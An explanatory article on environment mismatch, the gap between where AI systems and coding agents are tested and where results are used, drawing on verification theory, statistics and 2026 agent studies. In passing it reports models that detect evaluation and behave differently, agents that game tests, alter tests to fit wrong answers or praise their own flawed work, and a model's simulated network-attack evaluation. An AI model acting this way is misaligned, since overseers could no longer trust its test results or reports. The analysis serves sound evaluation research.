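# Environment mismatch between where an AI tests a claim and where it matters

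## What the error is and where it occurs

Environment mismatch occurs when the setting where a claim is tested differs from the setting where the result is used, in a way that can change whether the claim is true. The error can affect anyone who tests an AI system or uses one to test software. For example, a programmer might try out a change on a laptop and then release it to customers, or a government institute might let a model attack a practice network and then advise companies about real ones. Even a correctly run test can lead to a false belief, because the result may hold only where the test took place.

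### The three parts of a claim

The exact form of the problem comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove that programs meet their specifications. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verifier as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system S, a model of the environment E, and a property Φ. The verifier returns yes if S satisfies Φ in E, written S, E ⊨ Φ. Otherwise it returns no, typically with an example run that shows the violation.

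Verifiers write E down because it contains assumptions. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the example of a device driver, the code that operates a piece of hardware. E might then be a model of the operating system, and the proof holds for operating systems that behave like the model. *Sciduction* (2012) uses the same three inputs and warns that an incorrect model of the environment can cause verification to miss bugs.

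Every test runs a particular version of a system (S) in a particular environment (E) and checks it against a criterion for success (Φ), but testers rarely write E down. They report the result in a short sentence such as "the tests pass", which leaves out the environment, and readers assume it was the one they care about. They therefore infer S, E(target) ⊨ Φ from S, E(test) ⊨ Φ, which is sound only if the two environments agree in everything Φ depends on.

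The target environment is the setting the claim is about, where being wrong has consequences. The test environment is the whole setting in which the claim is checked. The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* from ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers, limits "test environment" to hardware, instruments, simulators, software tools and other support elements. For AI systems, the definition should also include permissions, people, stakes and what the model reads about its situation, because a model can respond to all of these.

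The error occurs in three settings. The first is software work, where coding agents (AI models that edit files and run commands) check their own changes, and the programmers who accept those changes rely on the results. The second is capability testing, where evaluators measure what a model can do, and companies and governments rely on the scores to decide on releases or judge risks. The third is safety testing, where evaluators try to find out how a model will behave after release. The people who rely on these tests include members of the public who will never hear of them.

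### A missing database column

In April 2026, a developer reviewed a coding agent's change to three similar web services. The change was supposed to time each service's call to an outside system and store the result in a database. All 1,297 tests passed, but something about the third service bothered the developer, who checked its database definitions and found no column for the timing value. The service calculated the value and attached it to an object in memory but never saved it to the database.

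The agent had left out the mapping, the line of code that ties a value on the object to a column in a table. It had also left out the migration, a script that alters the tables of an existing database. Production, the live system that real users and data depend on, normally has such a database, full of old rows. The tests instead used new databases generated from the code's own definitions. No test sent a timing value through the real code path, committed it to the database and read it back.

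These two weaknesses in the tests hid different halves of the defect. Thin coverage hid the missing mapping. A fresh database made from definitions that lack the column lacks it too, so a test that stored 1.25 seconds and then looked for the figure would have found nothing, even in the test environment. Environment mismatch hid the missing migration. If the agent had written the mapping and forgotten only the migration, the fresh database would contain the column and the same test would pass. In production, the table would still have its old shape, and the database would reject the new row. More tests on fresh databases would miss this, but a single test that started from last month's tables would catch it.

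The developer later reproduced both faults in a small exercise. With no mapping, the program silently dropped the timing value and saved everything else. With a mapping but no migration, the fresh database worked and the upgraded one raised an error. The full repair took three lines, but a programmer who added the missing test and fixed only what it caught would have made production worse, because writes that had been losing one value would have failed instead.

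A rough way to tell the two faults apart is to imagine running the check unchanged in the target environment. If the result flips, the environments differ in something that matters. If the check still passes while the property is false, the check is weak, and running it in a better environment will not fix it. By this standard, the April case was a coverage failure. The existing suite would presumably have passed even against a copy of the production database, because no test wrote the value. Fixing the coverage would still have left an environment mismatch.

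### What can differ

The most familiar differences are between machines. Agents often work on a programmer's laptop, which has accumulated access tokens, cached files and particular versions of tools over years of use. tianpan.co's *The Coding Agent That Passes Locally and Fails in CI*, a personal blog post, describes an agent that installs a package using a token already on the laptop, sees the command succeed and considers the task done. A continuous integration (CI) server is a shared machine that rebuilds and tests every proposed code change from a clean start. It has no stored credentials and few tools, so it exposes anything the project needs but doesn't declare. But a clean start can also hide errors. A CI server that builds its database from the code's definitions has no old tables, so it would not have caught the missing migration.

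Data and components differ too. SQLite, a small database that suits quick tests, accepts values that PostgreSQL would reject. Programmers also replace slow or awkward components with a stub or mock, which returns preset answers. Such a test shows how the surrounding code handles those answers but doesn't test the real component. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gives the example of an internal routine that passes its own test while the live service still uses the old behaviour. In 75.3% of the failed runs the paper examined, the agent had skipped the user's path or checked a substitute for it.

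Tools and permissions matter most where an agent could do damage, so testers put such agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. If an agent behaves well without network access or an administrator's password, that is weak evidence that it will behave well with both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that developers may never have tested a safeguard with the permissions and components present in deployment. The harness, the software that gives a model instructions and tools and carries out its actions, also often differs between testing and deployment. The AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and model together. The harness can count as part of S or E, as long as it stays fixed within the claim.

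The target environment also contains people, some of them opponents, whom a test may leave out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and performance in real use. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a spring 2026 test in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran an Anthropic model on a simulated company network. The model completed the whole 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access,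 but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that defenders may also be gaining from AI. Capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a hidden piece of data on a practice system, leave that gain out.

The absent penalty is a difference in stakes. Differences in stakes and in time are easy to overlook because a list of installed software doesn't show them. A test checks a system on one day, but the target environment keeps changing. Database tables fill up, and users' browsers may keep running an older copy of a page after the new one has passed its tests.

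A model's behaviour can also depend on what it believes about its situation, in the loose sense that cues in its instructions or surroundings change what it does. This has little counterpart in ordinary software. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report's press release as published by AAP, warns that some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A tester could copy every file in the target environment and still have a mismatch if one odd sentence in the instructions revealed to such a model that it was being tested.

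### False passes, false fails and convenience

A false pass is a check that succeeds in the test environment although the property fails in the target. A false fail is a check that fails in the test environment although the property holds in the target. ISTQB uses nearly the same terms, but defines a false pass as a test that misses a defect "actually present in the test object". The definition here is broader because it includes defects that arise only in the target. For example, code without its migration may work on a fresh database but fail on an old one.

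The test setting can also cause false failures. SWE-bench is a well-known set of coding tasks taken from real projects, and its original version had tests that could fail just because of the operating system or Python version, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Verifiers sometimes accept false failures on purpose. They model an environment that can do more than the real one, which makes a pass reliable but means that a failure may be spurious. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this works for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it would probably produce too many false alarms to be useful.

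Which error is worse depends on the claim. In software, a false pass usually does more harm because people investigate failures but stop looking after a pass. For dangerous capabilities, whether an error is a false pass or a false fail depends on how the claim is stated. An undefended practice network makes attacks easier, so the same run can produce a false pass for "this model can break into company networks" and a false fail for "this model cannot break into them".

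Testers know most of this but still test in convenient places, for understandable reasons. Realistic tests are slow and expensive. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Test Suite Was the Incident*, describes a social app for live music fans for which AI agents wrote almost all the features and tests. For every proposed change, the CI server built the back end, created a new database, ran every migration, loaded sample data, built the front end and tested it through a browser. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that testing some capabilities directly might require a model to carry out tasks involved in developing weapons.

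Convenient tests are also easier to score. Anthropic describes automatic graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, and human graders as slow and expensive but closest to expert judgement. However, the easiest thing to grade may not be what the tester wants to measure. A flight-booking agent can end a conversation by saying that the flight is booked, but only the database shows whether a reservation exists. Quick checks are still useful, since one that runs a hundred times a day will catch errors that a more faithful check, run twice a year, would miss for months. The error is to treat the quick check's result as if it came from the faithful one.

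### Passes that mislead for other reasons

Several other faults produce misleading results, and moving the test somewhere more realistic cures none of them. One is a check that asks the wrong question. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, traced an example in Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to make an explicit "flush" command, which pushes waiting text out at once, reach the output underneath. An agent running the Qwen model added a flush to every write instead, and left the explicit command as useless as before. The official test writes some text, flushes, writes again and then asks whether any flush reached the output. One had, thanks to the writes, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record after the write and called the flush command alone, the patch failed. Only the question had changed. (The patch had a fault of environment as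 well: it crashed on outputs that accept writes but have no flush, a kind of output the official test did not include.)

Agents that write their own tests are prone to this error because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes, the tests can share the agent's mistaken assumptions. A lenient judge causes a similar problem. Anthropic found that agents asked to assess their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a human can see that it is mediocre.

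When a test expects the wrong result, the fault is in the test itself and remains in any environment where the test runs. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up version of the SWE-bench benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently. It found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, but the description never mentions that name, so a sound solution that uses another name fails.

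Memorisation is also distinct from environment mismatch. When OpenAI gave its GPT-5.2 model a snippet of one task description, the model reproduced the exact published fix, including the class and method names. A score built on such recall overstates how well the model would do on unfamiliar problems. Testing the model on new problems would lower the score even if the test machine stayed the same, whereas making the machine more realistic would not change it.

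Cheating differs from environment mismatch in that the AI targets the test itself. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports experiments in which agents that could consult the tests satisfied them by writing the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration, leaving the software library they had been asked for unused or absent. This failure was already present in the test environment, where anyone who tried to use the library would have noticed it. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test is harder to classify. It resembles a cheat because it is responding to the test, but the case is also an environment mismatch, because the good behaviour is real during the test and disappears when the cues that revealed the test are gone.

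## When a result in one environment supports a claim about another

A check run in one environment can still be evidence about another. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how often a faulty system would pass the check. Bayes' rule, the probability theorem for updating a belief given evidence, gives the exact relation.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a programmer thinks that an agent's bug fix has a 0.6 chance of working in production. A fix that works there passes the quick check on the programmer's laptop 95% of the time. But the laptop has none of production's old data, so a fix that fails in production still passes 60% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the fix works is

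(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60) = 0.57 / 0.81 ≈ 0.70.

The pass raises the programmer's confidence that the fix works only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.70. If faulty fixes passed only 5% of the time, the same calculation would give 0.57 / 0.59, or about 0.97. Working fixes pass both checks equally often, so the difference comes entirely from how often faulty fixes pass.

A failure on the laptop is stronger evidence than a pass. Only 5% of working fixes fail there, against 40% of faulty ones, so a failure lowers the probability that the fix works from 0.60 to about 0.16. The programmer can reasonably use the laptop to reject fixes while requiring more than a laptop pass to accept one.

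Running the laptop check again adds little. If every run were an independent trial, ten passes in a row would raise the probability above 0.99. But a fix that passes because the laptop has no old data will pass tomorrow for the same reason. Say that 55 of the 60 percentage points come from faults the laptop can never expose and 5 from luck, such as a timing error that shows up only on some runs. Endless repetition removes the luck and leaves the rest, so the probability levels off at about 0.72. (This assumes that the 95% of working fixes that pass once would pass every time.)

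One run in a different environment provides far more evidence. Suppose a check on a copy of production's tables passes 95% of working fixes but only 10% of the faulty ones that passed on the laptop. A fix that passes both the laptop test and this check then has a probability of about 0.96 of working.

### Correcting for a different mix of tasks

When the two environments differ mainly in their mix of tasks, arithmetic can correct the result. Suppose a coding agent succeeds on 90% of tidy repositories (those with current documentation and a working build) and 40% of messy ones. On a benchmark with 80% tidy repositories, it scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80%. A company whose repositories are 30% tidy and 70% messy should expect 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40 = 55%, because the agent's success rate on each kind is the same but it gets more messy repositories.

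Statisticians call this direct standardisation. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, applies it to public rankings of AI agents, multiplying the success rate in each group of tasks by that group's share of the target and adding the results. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes the same correction, weighting each kind of task by how often users meet it.

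The new weights can also change which agent looks best. Suppose a rival agent succeeds on 80% of tidy repositories and 60% of messy ones. It scores 76% on the benchmark, below the first agent's 80%, but 66% at the company, where the first agent scores 55%. The rival does better overall once messy repositories make up more than a third of the work. Huang generalizes this into a measure of how far the mix must shift before the leading agent loses its lead, which is useful to a buyer who knows only roughly what the target looks like.

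The correction depends on two conditions, which Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) state formally in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*. Covariate shift means that the shares of the groups may change, but the chance of success within each group stays the same. Overlap means that every group in the target also appears in the test. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) builds both conditions into its definition of a deployment-weighted score.

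Suppose the company's messy repositories also need packages from a private server, and the agent succeeds on only 20% of them. The true figure is then 41%, not 55%. Neither the benchmark nor a count of the company's tidy and messy repositories would reveal this. Breitholtz and Johansson call the two conditions strong assumptions and point out that covariate shift cannot be verified statistically. Someone has to try the agent on the company's own messy repositories, or have a good reason to think they resemble the benchmark's.

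The problem is easier to see when the test omits a group entirely. If a fifth of the company's repositories use a programming language absent from the benchmark, the test provides no success rate for them. If another 30% are tidy and 50% are messy, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 47% to 67%, depending on the result for the untested fifth. Huang recommends reporting such a comparison as unsupported, or restricting the claim to the groups the test included.

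Even when both conditions hold, the gain can be modest. In a simulation where Huang knew the right answer, raw scores were off by 1.84 percentage points on average and standardised scores by 1.28. Reweighting also does not solve the problem of small samples. On the real leaderboards, close comparisons stayed unresolved more often than they changed direction.

### Why the settings differ

Whether a success rate carries over depends on what causes the two settings to differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a causal result transportable if a researcher can work out the answer for the target setting by combining experiments in the study setting with only observations of the target. In their example, someone wants to apply the results of a randomised trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at any given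 age in both cities, the researcher can weight the effect for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population, as in the repository calculation.

Now suppose that the researchers recorded language skill but not age. Skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it tends to vary with age, which does. Suppose also that the distribution of skill differs between New York and Los Angeles. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn languages younger, the Los Angeles average applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting it by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the average needs adjusting. The recorded data could look the same in both cases, so statistical analysis alone can't determine which calculation is right.

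Software testers can make the same mistake. They might group a benchmark's repositories by the length of their documentation when the agent actually benefits from good test suites, and careful teams tend to write both. Their forecast would then be too pessimistic for a company with short documentation and excellent tests. Groups that the agent affects, such as "tasks that needed many edits", can also mislead testers. The agent may make more or fewer edits in a different environment, so the share of such tasks in the target environment is partly a result of using the agent there.

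Pearl and Bareinboim use a selection diagram to record what the researcher believes about such differences. A diagram for the coding agent has three round nodes: the agent's configuration, the state of the repository, and success. Arrows run from both the configuration and the repository's state to success. Square nodes mark where the two settings may differ. Here the only square points at the repository's state, because the company's projects are messier. The absence of a square pointing at success represents the important assumption that the same agent on the same kind of repository succeeds equally often in both places. If this assumption is true, 55% is the right forecast.

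If the company's network blocks package downloads, the diagram needs a second square pointing at success, and reweighting by tidiness no longer gives the answer. The tester could add network access to the diagram as its own node and test the agent with and without that access, or skip the calculation and run the agent inside the company's network.

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that decides whether any such diagram allows the transfer and, if it does, returns the formula. If every node has a square, the settings share no known mechanism and nothing from the experiment can be transferred. The procedure cannot check whether the diagram is correct, and researchers have to draw it from what they know about the two settings. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this is demanding, but think it is better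 to write the assumptions down than to do as researchers usually do and "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

### A bound on the error in the target

Another approach is to measure how far apart two settings are and derive a worst case. The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes, such as a spam filter built from the mail of existing users and then given to a new one. The existing users' mail is the source and the new user's mail is the target. Apart from a term for sampling error, the theorem is

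target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

The divergence d measures how much the rate at which two classifiers disagree can change between the source and the target. The largest such change, over all pairs of classifiers in the family under consideration, is ½d. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single classifier in the family achieves. With a source error of 5%, a ½d of 10 points and a λ of 4 points, the target error can be no more than 19%.

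The theorem follows from combining three bounds. The filter's target error is at most the ideal classifier's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree in the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source by at most ½d. Their disagreement rate in the source is at most the sum of their error rates there.

A tester can estimate d without knowing any right answers in the target, by training a program to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more easily the program succeeds, the larger d is. An AI model that can tell evaluation from deployment is effectively such a program, so a bound that covered models of its kind would probably be loose. The theorem then could not rule out that the model behaves differently after release, though a loose bound is not evidence that it does.

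The problem with λ is worse because measuring it usually requires at least some labelled data from the target, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that source data alone is not enough because two different targets can be consistent with identical source data yet require different answers. A method that uses only source data therefore cannot guarantee a low error on both. Likewise, the fresh database in the April example would have looked the same whether or not the production table had a timing column.

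Breitholtz and Johansson examined 25 bounds of this general type and found that none of the papers proposing them had computed the whole bound. They then computed four themselves, on small image classifiers and under favourable assumptions. At first, all four allowed error rates above 100%, so they provided no information. Some became useful after they set aside part of the training data to construct a better starting point for the calculation.

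A language-model agent is much further from the theorem's assumptions. It takes a long series of actions rather than making one yes-or-no decision on an input that someone else has drawn. Each action changes what it sees next, so there is no fixed pool of inputs to sample and compare. The family of possible agents is also far too rich to search for the pair that disagrees most. Estimating λ would require knowing how agents perform in deployment, which is what the tester wanted to find out. The theorem is still useful for identifying ways a test can mislead. A low test error is weak evidence about deployment if the inputs differ greatly, or if the two settings call for different behaviour.

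Some statistical guarantees don't hold outside the environment where they were computed. *SCOPE* (2026) describes an AI judge that compares pairs of answers and abstains when it is unsure, with a threshold chosen to keep errors among its accepted judgements at or below 10%. When the researchers set the threshold on an easier benchmark and used it on a harder one, the error rate rose as high as 20%. When they set it on the harder benchmark and used it on the easier one, the error rate fell to between 3.5% and 6.7%, so the judge was abstaining more than it needed to. The paper advises resetting the threshold on data from the target environment whenever possible.

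### The extrapolator's circle

This advice is sound, but someone with plenty of target data may not need the test. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls the general problem the extrapolator's circle. In *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Steel asks how anyone could know that two settings are alike in the relevant ways without already knowing the answer in the target. A researcher who knows too little about the target is guessing, and one who knows enough to justify the inference no longer needs it.

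Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that reweighting faces a circular problem. Two populations can differ in how common some factor is, in how strongly it acts, or in whether it acts at all, and reweighting corrects only for the first difference. Extra lessons might help pupils in one school system and harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs them. Counting the pupils who take extra lessons would not reveal this. To find out how the lessons act in the second system, researchers might have to run the study they hoped to avoid.

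Steel replies that a partial comparison can be enough if it covers the right stages. In this method, comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the chain of causes in the setting they can study. They then compare the two settings only at the stages where an important difference is likely, preferably at a late stage that every earlier effect must pass through. If the late stages match, any earlier differences evidently didn't matter.

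The main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and it would be unethical to feed it to people to see which animal they resemble. Researchers instead compared how the three species break the poison down. Mice have a very effective second stage that makes it harmless, while rats and humans do not. Human cells also showed the same type of DNA damage as rat cells. These similarities made the rat the better guide to aflatoxin's effect on humans. Trott cautions that the human cells were in a dish while the rat cells were in living animals, which could account for part of the comparison's results.

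The method suits some software claims well. In the April example, every timing value had to end up in one database table, and the developer could have read the production table's column names without releasing anything. This would not prove that the whole service worked, but it would check the stage that any working version has to pass through.

Khosrowi thinks the method is weaker for predicting the effects of something nobody has tried in the target. Suppose that free bed nets reduced malaria in one region and a government wants to know whether they will do so in another. The nets work only if people hang them over beds, and some people use them for fishing. If nobody has handed out nets in the second region, there are no data on what people there do with them. Researchers can still test whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes and ask residents how they would use a net. Both are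 cheaper than a trial, but they can't establish whether the nets would reduce malaria there.

An unreleased model is in much the same position as the nets. Testers can confirm that its tools work on the production network and ask future users what tasks they would give it. But the stages between a model's instructions and its actions are much harder to trace than those between a program and a database, so Steel's method is less useful for claims about behaviour than for claims about code.

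### Works somewhere, works for us

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright is even more doubtful that causal claims carry over from one place to another. In *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012), she distinguishes three claims that people often confuse: that something works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good experiment can establish the first, but most decisions depend on the third, and the experiment provides no evidence of where else its result holds.

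Cartwright's leading case is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which combined feeding, health care and education for mothers. Malnutrition fell significantly, and World Bank evaluators credited this and other local nutrition programmes with half to three quarters of the fall in the areas it covered. Bangladesh copied the programme. Carers there learned more about feeding children, but one assessment found that after six years malnutrition was as common in areas with the programme as in areas without it.

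In Cartwright's analysis, a policy is rarely enough on its own to produce its effect. It needs supporting factors, and an experiment measures the policy's average effect given the mixture of those factors in that experiment. The result carries over when the same causal principle operates in the target and the supporting factors occur there in the same combinations and proportions, which Cartwright expects to be rare. Two places can be alike in dozens of ways and still differ in the one factor that matters, so following the usual advice to look for evidence from "similar" places doesn't ensure that a result will carry over. For example, some countries have wanted to copy Mexico's payments to mothers who attend clinics, although they lack a necessary supporting factor, the clinics themselves.

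A coding agent also relies on supporting factors, such as an install command that works, a test suite that runs, and perhaps a colleague who answers questions. A benchmark usually provides the first two for every task, so its results don't show how much the score depends on them.

Cartwright and Pearl essentially agree on what a valid transfer requires, but differ over how often anyone has the necessary knowledge. Cartwright observes that even three toasters on sale in the same city have different insides, so nobody should assume that two societies share a structure. Software engineers are better placed than economists because they can list the versions, permissions and database columns in both environments and compare them line by line. They can't do this for the people who will use the system, or for whatever inside a model makes it respond differently to different situations. Pearl's more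 optimistic view therefore fits claims about code better than claims about how a model will behave.

### Six arguments before a deployment claim

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, June 2026) turns these worries into a procedure for reviewers. The framework defines a sandbox more broadly than usual, as any controlled and instrumented environment for testing AI under limited risk. This includes driving simulators and supervised trials as well as locked-down computers. A sandbox result describes what a system did in that sandbox, on the cases that testers ran. Before anyone treats it as support for a claim about deployment, someone has to argue six further points.

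| Filter | What somebody has to argue | Example: an email agent tested on dummy accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The sandbox reproduces the features that the claim depends on | The dummy mail server delays and rejects messages as the real one does |
| Coverage | The cases include the events and attackers that the claim covers | Some incoming messages contain hostile instructions |
| Observability | The records would show a failure if one occurred | Logs include messages that the agent sent and then deleted |
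| Containment | Known limits hold on the harm the agent can do | Permission controls stop it from emailing strangers |
| Transfer | There is reason to expect the same result in the target | Results on a few real accounts match those on dummy ones |
| Governance | It is clear who reviews the records and how they affect the decision | A named reviewer sees the failed runs as well as the successes |

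For a particular claim, the reviewer then grades the evidence on fifteen more detailed dimensions as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The claim can be no stronger than the lowest grade among the dimensions it needs. One worked case covers agents that use software tools on imitation websites and accounts. The records of what the agents did can be complete and the runs easy to repeat, which earns two strong grades. But if nobody has shown that permission controls would hold on real accounts, the claim "this agent is safe on real accounts" rates as absent. The evidence then supports only the narrower claim that the agent completed these tasks with the authority it had in the sandbox.

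The framework separates repeatability from transfer because ten passes on a laptop are little more evidence than one that a test will pass elsewhere. It also allows a company to make a narrower claim. The company can put a tested barrier between an agent and anything dangerous, and claim only that the barrier holds, instead of proving that the agent will behave well with full access. The barrier needs its own evidence, and it may fail at the same time as the agent if both rely on the same faulty information.

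The weakest-link rule is deliberately crude. It gives a claim with one weak dimension the same rating as a claim with five, although a reviewer would surely prefer the former. The grades depend on judgement, and Singh and colleagues illustrate them with four worked cases, not new experiments. They also say that a rating is not a probability of safety and that strong grades on every dimension would not prove a claim. The rule is mainly useful for preventing a large number of test runs from obscuring something that nobody tested.

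### The size of the gap

None of these methods can determine the size of the gap in a given case. Bayes' rule requires a false-pass rate, reweighting requires success rates that hold in the target environment, and the framework's grades contain no quantities. There is also no typical gap to use instead. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which the correlation between rankings on different benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. In a planning competition that the paper also discusses, teams' rankings on public and private tasks correlated, but scores on the private tasks were 11.3 points lower on average. That drop would have mattered to a buyer who needed a certain level of performance, though perhaps not to one who was only choosing between teams.

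The gap between the two environments therefore has to be measured. Developers who forecast a model's behaviour and then observe it after release can even work out how much of the error came from each cause. For the bug fix, the programmer could collect changes known to fail in production and count how many pass on the laptop. Bugs reported by customers aren't enough, because they all passed the laptop check. The sample also has to include faulty changes that the laptop check would catch, so the programmer has to try some changes on a copy of production regardless of the laptop result.

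Suppose the programmer finds 20 such changes and 12 of them pass on the laptop. The false-pass rate is 60%, as before, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The probability that a fix works after it passes is then between 0.64 and 0.80, provided the next fault resembles the last 20.

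## What traces of coding agents show about their own checks

The harness around a coding agent usually keeps a log, or trace, of the commands the agent runs and the files it changes. Researchers can compare a trace with the results of tests the agent never saw and count how often the agent's own checks passed faulty work. Studies published in 2026 found that agents almost always check something before they stop, but that passing their own checks is weak evidence that the work is correct. Many misleading passes came from checks that would also have passed in the target environment, so these counts overstate how often environment mismatch is the cause.

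### What a passing self-check is worth

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. In one task, the agent has to complete a mathematical proof so that a proof checker accepts it. Each agent attempted every task three times. Three AI models read each trace and marked the moment when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that moment in a fresh copy of the environment and ran the official tests, which showed whether the solution was correct when the agent began to check it.

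The agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions. When a check found a fault, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, but when a check found none, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time. As with the bug fix tested on a laptop, a failure was much stronger evidence than a pass. A pass was still some evidence of correctness, since only 31.9% of first solutions were correct on average. The checks missed nearly four in ten of the incorrect solutions, and the agents repaired only about half of those they caught. These percentages contain some labelling error, since each model's labels were fully correct between 77% and 87% of the time on 20 traces that people had reviewed.

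A pass was even weaker evidence in FeatureArc, a benchmark in which agents extend their own earlier code. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws its tasks from the histories of real projects, where a feature typically grows over several stages. In one task, the first stage adds a command that starts a job, the second adds a command that also waits for the job to finish, and the third lets jobs take files as input. The agent receives one specification at a time. Hidden tests check each stage, but the agent isn't told the results and has to build the next stage on whatever it has written.

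Ten agents worked through 73 tasks with 263 stages. They ended 73.8% of stages with a passing test of their own, and 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. That is only about two percentage points above the 50.4% pass rate for all stages. The agents' own tests barely distinguished good work from faulty work, since by Bayes' rule about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests had ended with a passing self-test, compared with about 70% of the stages that failed them.

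Only 22.6% of stages that followed a failure passed the hidden tests, compared with 70.2% of those that followed a success. Stages that ended on a passing self-test did one or two points better in both groups, reaching 24.5% after a failure. The drop after a failure therefore comes mostly from faults in the code the agent was building on, rather than from worse self-tests. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

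The agents also dismissed most of the failures they saw. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing self-test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its change or older than it. It had run the same test on the original code, which would show whether the failure was already there, in only 23 of those 321 stages. Some of the dismissals must have been right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended on a failing test passed the hidden tests. A failing self-test was a far less reliable sign of faulty code here than Luo and colleagues found, probably because they recorded the first round of checks and Wang and colleagues recorded the last. By the last round, an agent has often fixed the failures it took seriously and left the ones it chose to ignore.

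### Why most of these are not mismatches

The 52.7% figure does not measure how often environment mismatch occurs. FeatureArc's agents worked in a container, a packaged copy of an operating system and its software, that already held everything the project needed, so there was little room for differences between machines. Many of the false passes came from tests that expected the wrong result, and running those tests in production would not fix them.

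Wang and colleagues examined 239 stages in which the hidden tests failed even though the agent had inherited no failed stage and its own tests covered every requirement and passed. In 54.4% of them the agent had used the wrong logic or misread the specification, and in another 24.3% it had missed a case or finished only part of the work. One of the researchers read the first unmet expectation in each of 60 randomly sampled stages of this kind. The specifications stated 34 of these expectations outright and implied another 12, and the remaining 14 followed from the existing code. The agents could therefore have worked out the right answer from material they had.

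Agents' own tests also miss errors in scientific programming. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested agents on finite element analysis, a numerical method that engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. In 73.1% of the 249 incorrect programs that agents submitted as finished, the agent's tests covered too few cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, tested a program for three-dimensional vibration only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. In 28.5%, the tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the program. Kimi K3 misunderstood a property of a material, used the same misunderstanding to calculate the expected answers, and passed its own tests.

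In 12% of the cases, the agent changed the test or its reading of the result to fit a wrong answer. None of these errors depends on where the test ran. A program can appear in several categories. The exact shares are uncertain because three AI judges agreed on the labels for only 104 of the 249 programs, and a fourth model decided the rest.

### Checks that miss the path users take

The most detailed evidence about what agents leave unchecked comes from FeatureLoop, a benchmark that researchers at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong published in October 2026. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* describes the benchmark's 61 tasks, which come from 34 repositories and include command-line tools, web services and browser applications. Each task starts with a rough request and adds requirements in later stages. The hidden tests use the software as a user would,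 through its public commands, programming interfaces or pages.

Twelve models attempted every task in three arrangements, for a total of 2,196 runs. When the agent received all the requirements at the start, the final success rate was 40.3%. It rose to 51.6% when the requirements came stage by stage, and to 64.1% when the agent also received reports of what was failing and had up to two attempts at a repair in each stage.

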